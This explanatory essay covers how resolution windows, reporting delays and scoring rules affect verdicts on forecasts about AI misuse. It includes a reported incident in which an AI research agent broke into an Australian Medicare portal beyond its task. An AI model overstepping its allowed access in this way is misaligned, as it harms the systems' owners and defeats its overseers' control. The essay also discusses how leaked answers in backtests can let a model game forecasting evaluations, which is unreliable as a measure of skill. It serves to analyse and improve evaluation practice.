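# Choosing resolution windows when judging predictions about AI misuse and harm

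## What a resolution window is and how its length changes a verdict

A resolution window is the period during which an event must happen for a prediction to count as correct. Without a window, a prediction such as "Criminals will use AI in a major cyberattack" can never be shown to be false, because the attack may always come later. Adding "before 1 January 2025" makes it possible to give a verdict by that date. People make dated predictions about AI misuse, and they also claim that released systems have turned out to be safe. Those safety claims also depend on a period of observation, whether or not the speaker mentions it.

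The length of the resolution window affects the verdict. Harm takes time to happen, and people take more time to notice and record it, so a judge who looks early will miss some of it. Whether the error favours the pessimist or the optimist depends on how the judge treats predictions that are still open. Counting them as failures makes warnings look exaggerated, while leaving them out overrepresents harms that happened quickly.

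### A question about AI misuse

Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) is a simple example of such a question. Metaculus is a platform where people give probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. The question, which opened on 28 September 2023, was whether a major attack would use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) "in some important way" before 1 January 2025. "Major" and "important" are loose words, so a question of this kind needs resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts. The rules appear in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. Credible sources had to report that the attack killed someone, did at least $10 million of damage, or stopped a medical facility, a government facility or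 a company worth at least $100 million from performing its basic functions.

The window was about fifteen months long. Metaculus resolved the question as No on 31 December 2024, by which time its 132 forecasters had lowered their estimate to 0.4%. That verdict is a good answer to the question, but it has no bearing on an attack in February 2025. Because it came on the last day of the window, it also left no time for reports of a December attack to come in.

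For an event that may or may not happen, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* let the author choose the resolution date according to the period of interest. Nothing about cyberattacks made fifteen months the right length, so another author could have picked 2024 or 2030, and the verdict on the same danger might have been different.

### The harm, the notice and the record

Three dates matter to a judge: when the harm happens (its event time), when someone notices it, and when it appears in whatever record the judge consults. A window can close between any two of these dates.

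The dates of a 2026 incident in Australia are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a government minister released. Early on the morning of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Because the agent's task was research, this is a harm caused by an AI system rather than human misuse, but the dates can be used in the same way. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The public learned of it on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare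 system* (2026).

Suppose a forecaster had predicted that spring that an AI agent would break into a government health system, and the judge rules on the window's closing day from public information. The breach has happened by 30 June, so the prediction is correct whether the window ends on 30 June, 31 August or 30 September. But if the window ends on 30 June, the verdict is No, because nobody has reported the breach. If it ends on 31 August, the verdict is still No, because OpenAI knows about the breach but the judge does not. If it ends on 30 September, the verdict is Yes.

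The 96 days between the breach and its disclosure are a reporting delay, the time from a harm to its appearance in the record used for judging. Latency is the time from a cause, such as a model's release or the disclosure of a software flaw, to the harm it leads to. A judge can allow for reporting delay by keeping the deadline for the event and ruling some months later. Ruling later doesn't help with latency, because if a harm typically takes three years to develop, a one-year window will still miss most of it.

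Some criteria require an event to be recorded, as well as to happen, before the window closes. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. A launch took place, but the criteria also required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, so the question was partly about what the Department would announce.

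The same thing happens, less visibly, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The question opened on 19 December 2025. To resolve as Yes, it required an attack that made substantial use of AI and disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries before 1 July 2026, for instance through an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million. A government, a major security firm or a similar body also had to attribute the attack to a state actor by the same deadline. Attribution takes investigation, so the window for the attack itself was shorter than the question's six months. A power cut in mid-June would have counted only if one of these bodies had attributed it to a state within about two weeks. The last crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as No.

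Some of what happened in those six months became public afterwards. On 10 September, the AI company Anthropic reported misuse of its Claude models that it had observed between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes all of RAND's window. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes one case, in which an actor whose conduct matched Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This case probably would not have changed the verdict, because RAND's criteria excluded espionage that causes no disruption. But a disruptive attack from the same months could also have become public through such a report, ten weeks too late to affect the verdict.

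### What a No leaves open

If a resolution window closes before the predicted event has happened, the judge knows only a lower limit on when it will happen, if it ever does. Statisticians call this right-censoring. For example, the Metaculus question "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" covered dates up to 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "> March 29, 2022". A No on a yes-or-no question gives the same information but is easier to misread. RAND's No means "later than 30 June 2026, or never".

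A qualifying attack could plausibly still happen later. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland, four of them successful, and quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Swiss attacks would have failed RAND's criteria in any month, since Switzerland is not on the list and nobody knows who was behind them. They show that a No in July was weak evidence about November, though not that the forecasters who gave 4% were wrong.

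### The constant-hazard formula

Whether a quiet period is surprising depends on how much the forecaster expected to happen in it. The useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates (2020)* defines it using the expected number of events in a very short interval. When the interval is too short for more than one event, that number equals the probability of an event.

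The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)*, which applies the idea to AI agents failing at long tasks, compares it to radioactive decay. Write λ for the yearly hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year without the event is exp(−λ), the chances for successive years multiply, and so the chance of getting through t years is exp(−λt). What remains is the chance that the event has happened:

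P(event by t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Take a forecaster who gives a 20% chance that some kind of AI misuse will happen within five years. Then exp(−5λ) = 0.8, which makes λ about 0.0446 per year. The chance for the first year alone is 1 − exp(−0.0446), or about 4.4%. (Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, slightly too low, because a first event in year five requires four quiet years before it.)

This forecaster therefore gave a quiet first year a probability of more than 95%, so twelve months without an event don't refute the prediction. The quiet year does lower the forecast, but only to 1 − exp(−4λ), about 16.3% for the four years left. The figure falls to 12.5% after two quiet years, 8.5% after three, and 4.4% after four, which matches the original probability for the first year. The forecast falls only because less time remains, since λ is the same throughout.

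A quiet first year also does little to settle a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance over five years and a sceptic gives it 2%. The first expected a quiet first year with a probability of 95.6%, and the sceptic with 99.6%. A quiet year is therefore about 1.04 times as likely on the sceptic's view, which is almost no evidence. Even five quiet years favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2. A quiet first year counts for more against a bold prediction. Someone who gives 90% over five years has implied a 37% chance for the first year, so a quiet one should start to worry them.

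Forecasters also use the formula to estimate a probability from past counts. *AlphaBet (2026)*, a study of AI forecasting agents, includes the version 1 − exp(−kt/n), where k is the number of events over n years and t is the number of years remaining. Three qualifying attacks in six years, with half a year remaining, would give a probability of about 22%. The formula doesn't work for misuse without precedent, because k is zero and the resulting probability is exactly zero.

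Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, suggests a constant yearly risk as a way to judge long forecasts early, such as a 30-year earthquake forecast for California that runs until 2038. It remains an assumption, and for AI misuse it may be a poor one. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard (2026)* points out that a constant hazard makes a software flaw as likely to be exploited on day 1 as on day 300 after disclosure, whereas the risk tends to decay with age. Its authors use a Weibull model, which raises λt in the formula to a power, the shape parameter. A shape below 1 gives a hazard that falls over time, and a shape above 1 gives one that rises. The same 20% over five years then divides up quite differently:

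| Hazard over time | Chance in year one | Chance in the next four years, after a quiet first year |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.5) | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| Rising (shape 2) | 0.9% | 19.3% |

A quiet first year is fairly reassuring if the hazard is falling, but almost meaningless if it is rising. Which pattern fits AI misuse is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of misuse. There is some reason to suspect that the hazard is rising for cyberattacks. According to The Hacker News, the Swiss agency told reporters that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, though this is a count of tools, not attacks.

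### Fixed-date and any-time events

All of this applies only to events that can happen on any day. An election result arrives on a known date, so a month without a result is no evidence about who will win, and a longer window adds nothing once it includes the day of the count. Lehmann calls events with a known date "time-fixed" and events that can happen on any day "time-varying". Most AI misuse has no schedule, though a little is tied to a calendar, such as a faked recording in the last week of a campaign.

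An any-time prediction can come true on any day of the window, but it can fail only at the end. The reverse is true of a claim that a system will cause no harm, because a single harmful incident can refute it on any day, but it can be confirmed only when the window ends.

The lopsidedness seems to affect the forecasts themselves. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) sorted Metaculus questions by hand and compared calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, for 775 fixed-date events and 798 that could happen early. Among events that forecasters had given a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date ones occurred, but only 17.1% of those that could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann attribute this to impatience, arguing that people raise their probabilities because an early Yes brings an early reward. They concede that a bias in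 how people think about such events could be hard to distinguish from impatience, although the gap persisted when they compared each forecaster's own predictions and balanced the topics.

When a prediction of AI misuse has not been confirmed by its deadline, the window may have been too short for the harm to happen and come to light, or the forecast may have been too high. The missed deadline alone doesn't show which. A longer window helps, up to a point, by giving the harm more time to occur and be discovered. If the window is too long, however, the models in question may be out of use before the verdict arrives, which is too late for anyone deciding whether to release them.

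## How early and pending outcomes distort a forecasting record

A single missed deadline is weak evidence about a forecaster, so judges usually check the calibration of a whole record. This check works once every resolution window in the record has closed. Before then, the questions that have already resolved are not representative of those still open.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of Yes to each of 100 independent questions about AI misuse. Each question has a ten-year window, the true chance of a Yes in that window is also 30%, and the hazard rate is constant. The expected number of questions resolved Yes after t years is 100 × (1 − 0.7^(t/10)), which is 3.5 after one year, 6.9 after two, 16.3 after five and 30 after ten. Questions can resolve No only at the end of the tenth year, when about 70 do so at once.

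After two years, about 7 questions have resolved Yes, none have resolved No, and 93 are still open. If the judge scores only the resolved questions, the 30% forecasts look far too low, because every one of those events happened. If the judge counts open questions as No, the same forecasts look far too high, because only 7% of the events happened. The fair comparison at this point is between the 7 events that happened and the 6.9 that the forecasts implied by then, but to make it the judge has to know or assume how the forecaster spread the 30% over the decade.

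The two shortcuts also change which forecaster scores best. The table below adds a sceptic who gives every question a probability of 2% and a pessimist who gives every question 90%. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better.

| Forecast on every question | Resolved questions only, year 2 | Open questions counted as No, year 2 | All questions, year 10 |
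|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The pessimist looks almost perfect if only resolved questions are scored, and the sceptic scores best if open questions are counted as No. The accurate forecaster scores best only when all the windows have closed. After two years, counting open questions as No gives the accurate forecaster a better Brier score (0.12) than their final score (0.21), even though their calibration looks terrible. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the record is sound.

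For claims of safety, a harm that occurs early refutes the claim instead of confirming it. If the 100 statements had been "this harm will not happen within ten years", the record after two years would contain 7 refuted claims and no confirmed ones. Anyone who looked only at settled cases would conclude that reassurances about AI are always wrong.

### Lehmann's simulation and the Metaculus data

Lehmann calls the first of these errors surprisingly-early bias, in which the record includes events that happened before their deadline but omits similar events still pending. It is related to survivorship bias, such as studying battle damage only on the aircraft that returned. For example, the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the US Geological Survey had put the 30-year chance of a quake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. The forecast runs until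 2038, so the outcomes for the many places that have stayed quiet so far are still pending. Counting Ridgecrest without them makes the forecast look too low.

Lehmann showed that this bias can arise without any mistake by the forecaster. He simulated a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes but always gave the true probability that an event would happen by its deadline. The simulation had 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten moments, from a tenth of the way through the simulated period to its end. At each of the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied. Forecasts and frequencies matched only at the end, when every deadline had passed.

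The real data were 435,259 Metaculus forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no questions, all resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) were scheduled to resolve after that, and they were in the data because the event had happened early. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in August 2021. For a given forecast, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often when Lehmann included these 35 questions than when he left them out.

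All 35 answers were Yes, so the direction of that shift was certain and only its size matters. The shift is modest for Metaculus, but it came from fewer than one question in fifty. A record made up mostly of ten-year questions would look much more like the 100-question example.

In an unfiltered record, surprisingly-early bias can also make forecasters who overstate risks appear well calibrated, because it partly cancels the overstatement that Hoga and Lehmann found for events that can happen on any day.

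### What the remedy discards

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the questions whose scheduled date has passed when the analyst collects the data, however early they resolved. Hoga and Lehmann point out that sorting questions by the actual time to the event instead brings the bias back, because the quickest group consists of events that came sooner than expected. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias.

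The filter excludes valid verdicts. Kabul certainly fell, but a filtered record would have omitted the question about it for five years. In the 100-question example, the filter excludes everything until the tenth year, and for the Californian earthquake forecast it excludes everything until 2038.

The remaining forecasts are mostly short-range. In Hoga and Lehmann's Metaculus sample, which they filtered in this way, half of the forecasts had horizons of 118 days or less, although a handful had horizons of seven years. Long forecasts are also scarce on PredictionBook, an older site for amateur forecasters, where an analysis of 47,548 predictions found that 1,369, or about 3%, ran for more than five years. A forecaster's filtered record is therefore good evidence of their skill at predicting events within a year, but provides little evidence about their ability to predict AI harms that take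 a decade to develop.

### Forty-one questions about AI dates

Metaculus questions about AI show how easily resolved cases can mislead. A reviewer examined 41 questions, now several years old, that asked when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved. Six of those seven developments came earlier than the community expected, and five came before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening. The resolved questions alone would suggest that AI was developing faster than forecasters expected.

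The reviewer suspected a selection effect, because early arrivals are the first to resolve when most questions look far ahead. So he went back to all 41 and worked out how likely the community had thought it that each would have resolved by the time of the review:

| Community's probability of resolution by the review | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
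| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

Even at the lowest probability in each range, the 11 questions in the last three rows should have produced about six resolutions, but they produced four. The 30 questions in the first row are weak evidence, because "below 25%" is compatible with anywhere from zero to seven resolutions. If anything, forecasters expected too much too soon, which is the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggested. The sample is tiny, and one of the five questions in the last row arguably should have resolved already, which would bring that row to three out of five and weaken the finding further.

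The same reviewer's count of yes-or-no questions supports the same conclusion. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date less than a year ahead, the median forecasts implied about 17 Yes verdicts, but there were 11. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be about 2.5%. They probably weren't, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them together. Surprisingly-early bias can't explain the shortfall, because it adds Yes verdicts. None of this shows that forecasters overrate AI progress today, but checking the open questions as well as the resolved ones is still useful.

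Some questions were still open because their date had passed and nobody had ruled on them. The person who wrote many of the AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. Lehmann's filter doesn't correct for this, because the analysis leaves out any question without a verdict, whatever its scheduled date. Moderators seem likely to rule faster on a striking Yes than on an uneventful No, which would reintroduce the bias.

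### How platforms close and correct questions

A forecasting record also depends on the rules of the platform that produced it. Platforms largely agree on resolving a question early once the event happens. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, sets out the terms of one such contract in *AIPAUSE*. The contract is on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind will pause some AI development for safety reasons before a given date. It expires early if a company pauses, but otherwise holders of No wait until that date. Metaculus also resolves questions early, and its moderators can move the closing time back to an earlier moment when the answer was still uncertain.

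For questions about events that might never happen, Metaculus once advised question writers to set the closing date half to two thirds of the way to the resolution date. According to the Metaculus FAQ that replaced this advice, the old scoring system had made it necessary. The closing date must now be at least an hour before the resolution date and can be much earlier.

Retroactive closing means moving a question's closing date back to before the event once the answer is known, so that forecasters don't lose points when something happens early. Metaculus allows it only if the timing of the event is unknown and has no effect on the answer. It suits a question about whether a rocket launch will succeed, because a launch in May is about as likely to work as one in March. It doesn't suit "Will there be an AI-enabled attack before 2030?", because each month without an attack makes a Yes less likely.

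Platforms differ more over late evidence, which matters a good deal for misuse that takes months to discover. Kalshi's contract on AI pauses excludes revisions made to its sources after expiry, but Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) lets the exchange postpone expiry when the data needed for a verdict are missing. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open resolved a 2017 question about Marburg virus using the latest World Health Organization data available on 31 December, so a December case published in January would not have counted.

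Some markets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, allow a grace period for an event to be reported. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more would happen before August 2025. The earthquake had to happen in the window, but the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list it. Markets on presidential orders were stricter. They resolved as No if an order did not appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, even if the president had signed it.

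Prediction markets differ in how easily a resolution can be corrected. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or too early. Others then have two hours to object. According to the archive, a proposal that the evidence supported at the time can stand even if contrary evidence emerges later. Winners can cash in as soon as the market resolves, so a later reversal would be hard to carry out. Corrections are easier on Manifold, where moderators ask a creator who resolved a market too early to reopen it. If the creator refuses and events turn out differently, the moderators can change the resolution themselves.

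Metaculus may change a verdict that was wrong "given the information available at the time", and a question's author can provide for later corrections in its text. For the Australian Medicare breach, the general rule would not clearly have required correcting a No from 31 August once the news came out, because that No matched what was public at the time. The No might have stayed in the record permanently unless the question provided for a correction.

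### Why an early Yes rewards overstatement

Early resolution can distort the forecasts themselves as well as the record. Platforms try to keep forecasts honest with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. But these rules can lose that property when how long a question stays open depends on its answer.

Suppose an attack can come only at the end of June or the end of December. The chance in June is 20%, and if June is quiet, the chance in December is also 20%. The honest forecast in January is 36%. Now let the platform average each forecaster's daily scores over the days that the question was open. If the attack comes in June, the January forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up only half, because the forecaster will have updated in July. The June attack therefore gets double weight, and the forecast with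 the best expected score is

(0.20 + ½ × 0.16) / (0.20 + ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.64) ≈ 47%

where 0.16 is the chance of a December attack and 0.64 the chance of none. A forecaster who says 47% in January and 20% in July will, on average, beat an honest one.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same trick, using the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, and explains how the platform blocks it. When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for each remaining day until the scheduled close and includes those days in the average. The January forecast then always counts for half, and 36% is again the best answer. However, people who correctly predicted an early event get a disappointingly small score. Closing the question retroactively would prevent this but bring back the double weight. Not every platform has solved the wider problem. Sempere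 and Lawsen found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper.

Zeros can't cure impatience, though, because the points for an early Yes still arrive early. Hoga and Lehmann derive how far an impatient forecaster should shade a forecast under the Brier score. If p is the true probability, e the chance of an early Yes, and r the extra value of an early reward over a late one, the best forecast is

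(p + e·r) / (1 + e·r)

In the June and December example, someone who values a June reward 10% more than a December one should say 37% instead of 36%, and someone who values it 50% more should say 42%.

The effect in the Metaculus data is of a similar size. For events that happen 30% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model gives an average forecast of 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if the event can come early. In a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as would be expected if impatience were the cause. This is limited evidence against the idea that people simply find dramatic events too easy to imagine.

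Their preferred solution is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to hold back all rewards until then. Commercial exchanges have a reason to pay sooner. Kalshi's *When do markets close and settle?* explains that the exchange tries to speed up early settlement so that users can reinvest their money. A Yes bet on an AI pause might then pay out within weeks, while a No bet ties up money until the deadline. Unless the exchange pays enough interest to make up for the wait, the price may somewhat overstate the chance of a pause.

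Commentators build reputations in much the same way outside forecasting platforms. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe can get credit within a month if one happens, but someone who predicts that nothing will happen has to wait years.

### Leaked answers in tests of AI forecasters

New questions take months or years to resolve, so researchers often backtest AI forecasters by restricting a model to information from before some past date and asking it about events since then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing questions that have already resolved can give away the answers. One example is a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher in 2025 used the question because it had already resolved, the answer had to be No.

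When a question asks whether an event will happen before a deadline, and the event could happen on any day, an early resolution usually means the answer is Yes. Selecting questions that have already resolved can therefore leak their answers. Halawi and colleagues built a widely used test set from questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, and it could only have resolved twelve years early if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in a set by Tao and colleagues.

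These percentages measure how many answers a model could deduce, not how many any model actually deduced. A model gains only if it treats the question as a test item with a known answer. But the possible gain is large compared with the differences such tests try to detect. If a model cut its Brier score from 0.2 to nearly zero on a tenth of the questions, its average would improve by about 0.02. On questions that resolved in 2021, the elaborate weighting behind the former "Metaculus Prediction" improved on the ordinary community forecast by only 0.001.

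Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. This is essentially Lehmann's filter, and it has the same drawback of shrinking an already small pool of suitable questions.

The filter doesn't work if someone wrote the questions after the event. Dai and colleagues generated theirs from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Few people would think to ask that unless a body had been found there. Dai and colleagues added altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by picking up on such clues. Every deadline in a set like this may have passed, so checking the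 dates wouldn't reveal the problem.

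## Scoring a forecast before its outcome is known

Judges can avoid surprisingly-early bias by waiting for every deadline to pass, but then a ten-year forecast goes ten years without a score. Whether they can give a fair partial score sooner depends on what the forecaster wrote down.

Suppose that in January 2026 someone gives a 30% chance that AI agents will black out a city by the end of 2035. If two years pass without such a blackout, a judge can't yet score the forecast, because 30% over ten years is compatible with either 1% or 25% for the first two. If the forecaster had also written "7% by the end of 2027 and 16% by the end of 2030", the judge could now score the 7%. When a forecast gives probabilities for several deadlines, a judge can score each one as its deadline passes.

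### Proper scoring rules

A partial score is useful only if the scoring rule is proper, so that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. Write S(G, T) for the penalty when someone forecasts G and the outcome is T, and E_F for the average over outcomes according to the forecaster's real belief F. The rule is proper if

E_F S(F, T) ≤ E_F S(G, T)

for every alternative forecast G, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when G = F.

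In symbols, the Brier score for a single yes-or-no forecast f with outcome o is (f − o)². If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero only when f = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The absolute difference between f and o is not a proper score, because someone who believes the probability is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 30% but only 0.30 for forecasting 0%.

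Well-meant adjustments can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Good Judgment Open weighted each forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's open period in which they had taken part. Sempere and Lawsen describe an extreme case in which this weighting made 100% the best forecast to submit for an event with a 1% chance.

### A score cut off at the evaluation time

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of when something will happen. A judge who evaluates the forecast at time τ can cut the score off there:

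∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

Times are measured from the date of the forecast. The event happens at time t, and s stands for each possible deadline between 0 and τ. F(s) is the forecaster's probability that the event will happen by s. The term 1{s ≥ t} equals 1 if the event has happened by s and 0 if it hasn't. The squared gap is the Brier score for the question "Will it happen by s?", and the integral adds up these scores over every deadline so far. If the event hasn't happened by τ, 1{s ≥ t} is zero for every s in the integral, so the judge can compute the score without knowing t.

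Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that this score is strictly proper for the part of the forecast before τ. The forecast for later dates doesn't affect the score. The score also works for events that may never happen, since F can level off at, for example, 30% instead of reaching 100%.

For forecasts about AI misuse, the judge has to fix τ without regard to the outcome, so an evaluation prompted by a recent attack doesn't qualify. The judge also has to know whether the event had happened by τ, so τ should precede the day of judging by at least the usual reporting delay.

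### Two forecasters after two years

Suppose a sceptic thinks that the hazard rate of some attack is a constant 0.1 a year and a pessimist thinks it is 0.5. The sceptic's F(s) is 1 − exp(−0.1s), which gives an 18% chance of an attack within two years. The pessimist's is 1 − exp(−0.5s), which gives 63%. After two years their scores are as follows (lower is better):

| What has happened | Sceptic | Pessimist |
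|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| An attack at the end of year one | 0.75 | 0.29 |

If nothing has happened, each score is the integral of F(s)² over the two years. If the attack came at year one, the judge adds the integral of F(s)² over the first year to the integral of (1 − F(s))² over the second. The sceptic's score is then 0.003 + 0.742, so nearly all the penalty comes from giving low probabilities for deadlines after the attack. The pessimist's score is 0.058 + 0.233.

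A single case is weak evidence of which forecaster is more accurate. If the hazard really is 0.5, there is a 37% chance of two years without an attack, and the pessimist would then lose despite being right. Even if an attack came in month 21, the sceptic would score better, because the pessimist's forecasts were too high for every deadline until then. Overall, a pessimist who is exactly right would lose this comparison about 44% of the time, compared with about 15% for a sceptic who is exactly right. The more accurate forecaster wins by 0.18 on average, so the difference should show up over many independent cases.

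Other proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. The logarithmic score is −ln F′(t) if the event has happened, where F′(t) is the forecast's probability density at the time of the event, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't. After two years without an attack, the sceptic's penalty is 0.2 and the pessimist's is 1.0, so the sceptic still leads. But for the attack in month 21, the penalties are about 2.5 and 1.6, so the pessimist leads. Both rules reward honest forecasts on average, but a judge who chooses between them afterwards can decide which forecaster wins.

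### A test with five simulated forecasters

Taggart and colleagues compared ways of scoring forecasts early, using a simulation where they knew which forecasters should score best. Each of 10,000 products goes through three stages of random length, which average three months, two months and one month, and then fails. Five imaginary forecasters predict when each product will fail. Lucy knows only how lifetimes vary overall. Muli also knows the length of each product's first stage, and Hannah knows the first two. All three make the best possible use of what they know. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah, but Penny wrongly thinks the final stage averages half a month, and Omar wrongly thinks it averages three months. A sound score should put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy.

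| Average CRPS (lower is better) | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures known | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Month 4, failed products only | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.13 |
| Month 6, score cut off | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Month 12, score cut off | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

After four months, only about 21% of the products have failed. If the judge scores only those, Penny beats Hannah, because the best forecast for a sample of early failures is one that assumes early failure. In a debate about AI misuse, Penny would be the commentator who always expects the next attack too soon.

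A more careful method from survival analysis, the survival-CRPS, also put Penny first when Taggart and colleagues applied it at two months. It cuts off the score at two months for products that are still working, but not for those that have failed. Forecasters are therefore penalized for any probability they placed after month two if the product fails before then, but get no credit for it if the product survives.

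At both six and twelve months, Hannah has the best cut-off CRPS and Muli scores better than Lucy, even though about 45% of the products are still working at six months. Omar scores better than Muli at six months but worse at twelve, because his extra knowledge makes his forecasts better for deadlines up to about six and a half months and his exaggerated final stage makes them worse after that. An early score measures skill at short deadlines, which is one reason to choose checkpoints in advance.

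The method also works on real data in which the event usually doesn't happen within the window. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used it to compare two systems that predict when rivers will flood. In more than 81% of 665 forecast runs, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day window. The cut-off score still distinguished between the systems, with average penalties of 3.3 and 3.7 hours (p = 0.03). There are far fewer forecasts of AI misuse, and a single change in the technology could affect many of them at once, so it will be harder to tell forecasters apart.

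### Median dates and mean dates

Many forecasters give a date instead of a set of probabilities. Often it is the median, or 50% quantile, which is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 10% quantile is the date by which they give the event a 10% chance.

Judges can score a quantile early if they replace every predicted or actual date after a cutoff date τ with τ. For a quantile at level α, a predicted date x and an actual date t, the penalty is then α(t − x) if the event comes after the predicted date and (1 − α)(x − t) otherwise. The replacement is sound because it leaves quantiles in order. For example, if a forecaster's median is 2031 and τ is the end of 2028, their honest median for "the event date or the end of 2028, whichever comes first" is the end of 2028.

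The drawback is that all predictions beyond τ get the same score. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, a median of the end of 2026 gets a penalty of half of two years, or 1.0, but medians of 2031 and 2060 both get no penalty. In the simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90% quantiles both fell beyond month six for about 97% of the products. Taggart and colleagues found no significant difference between them at that point with 10,000 products, and needed 500,000 to detect one. The 10% quantiles didn't have this problem. For slow AI harms, a judge can start scoring a forecast of the date by which there is a 10% chance of harm sooner than a forecast of the median.

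Mean dates are different, because a mean depends on what happens after τ. Suppose Ann and Ben both give an 80% chance that an attack will come exactly one year from now. If it doesn't, Ann expects it at year three and Ben at year five. Their mean times are 1.4 and 1.8 years, both within a two-year evaluation. At year two the judge will have seen either an attack at year one or nothing, and Ann and Ben agree on the probabilities of both. Under any scoring rule, the same answer therefore has the best expected score for both of them, so the rule can't give both an incentive to report their real means. Taggart and colleagues prove the general result. If the event might never happen, its mean time isn't finite.

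### Forecasts that fall as quiet time passes

Many forecasts of AI misuse are single probabilities with a deadline. A conditional prediction curve fills in the dates between, using an assumption about the hazard rate. It gives the forecast at each later time on the condition that the event hasn't happened and the forecaster has learned nothing else. If someone gives a probability p at time s that an event will happen before a deadline D, and the hazard is constant, the forecast at a later time t is

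1 − (1 − p)^((D − t)/(D − s))

The exponent is the share of the window that remains. For the earlier five-year forecast of 20%, the formula gives the same 8.5% after three quiet years. A platform could apply the formula automatically, so that a forecast nobody came back to update wouldn't stay at 20% and inflate the crowd's average.

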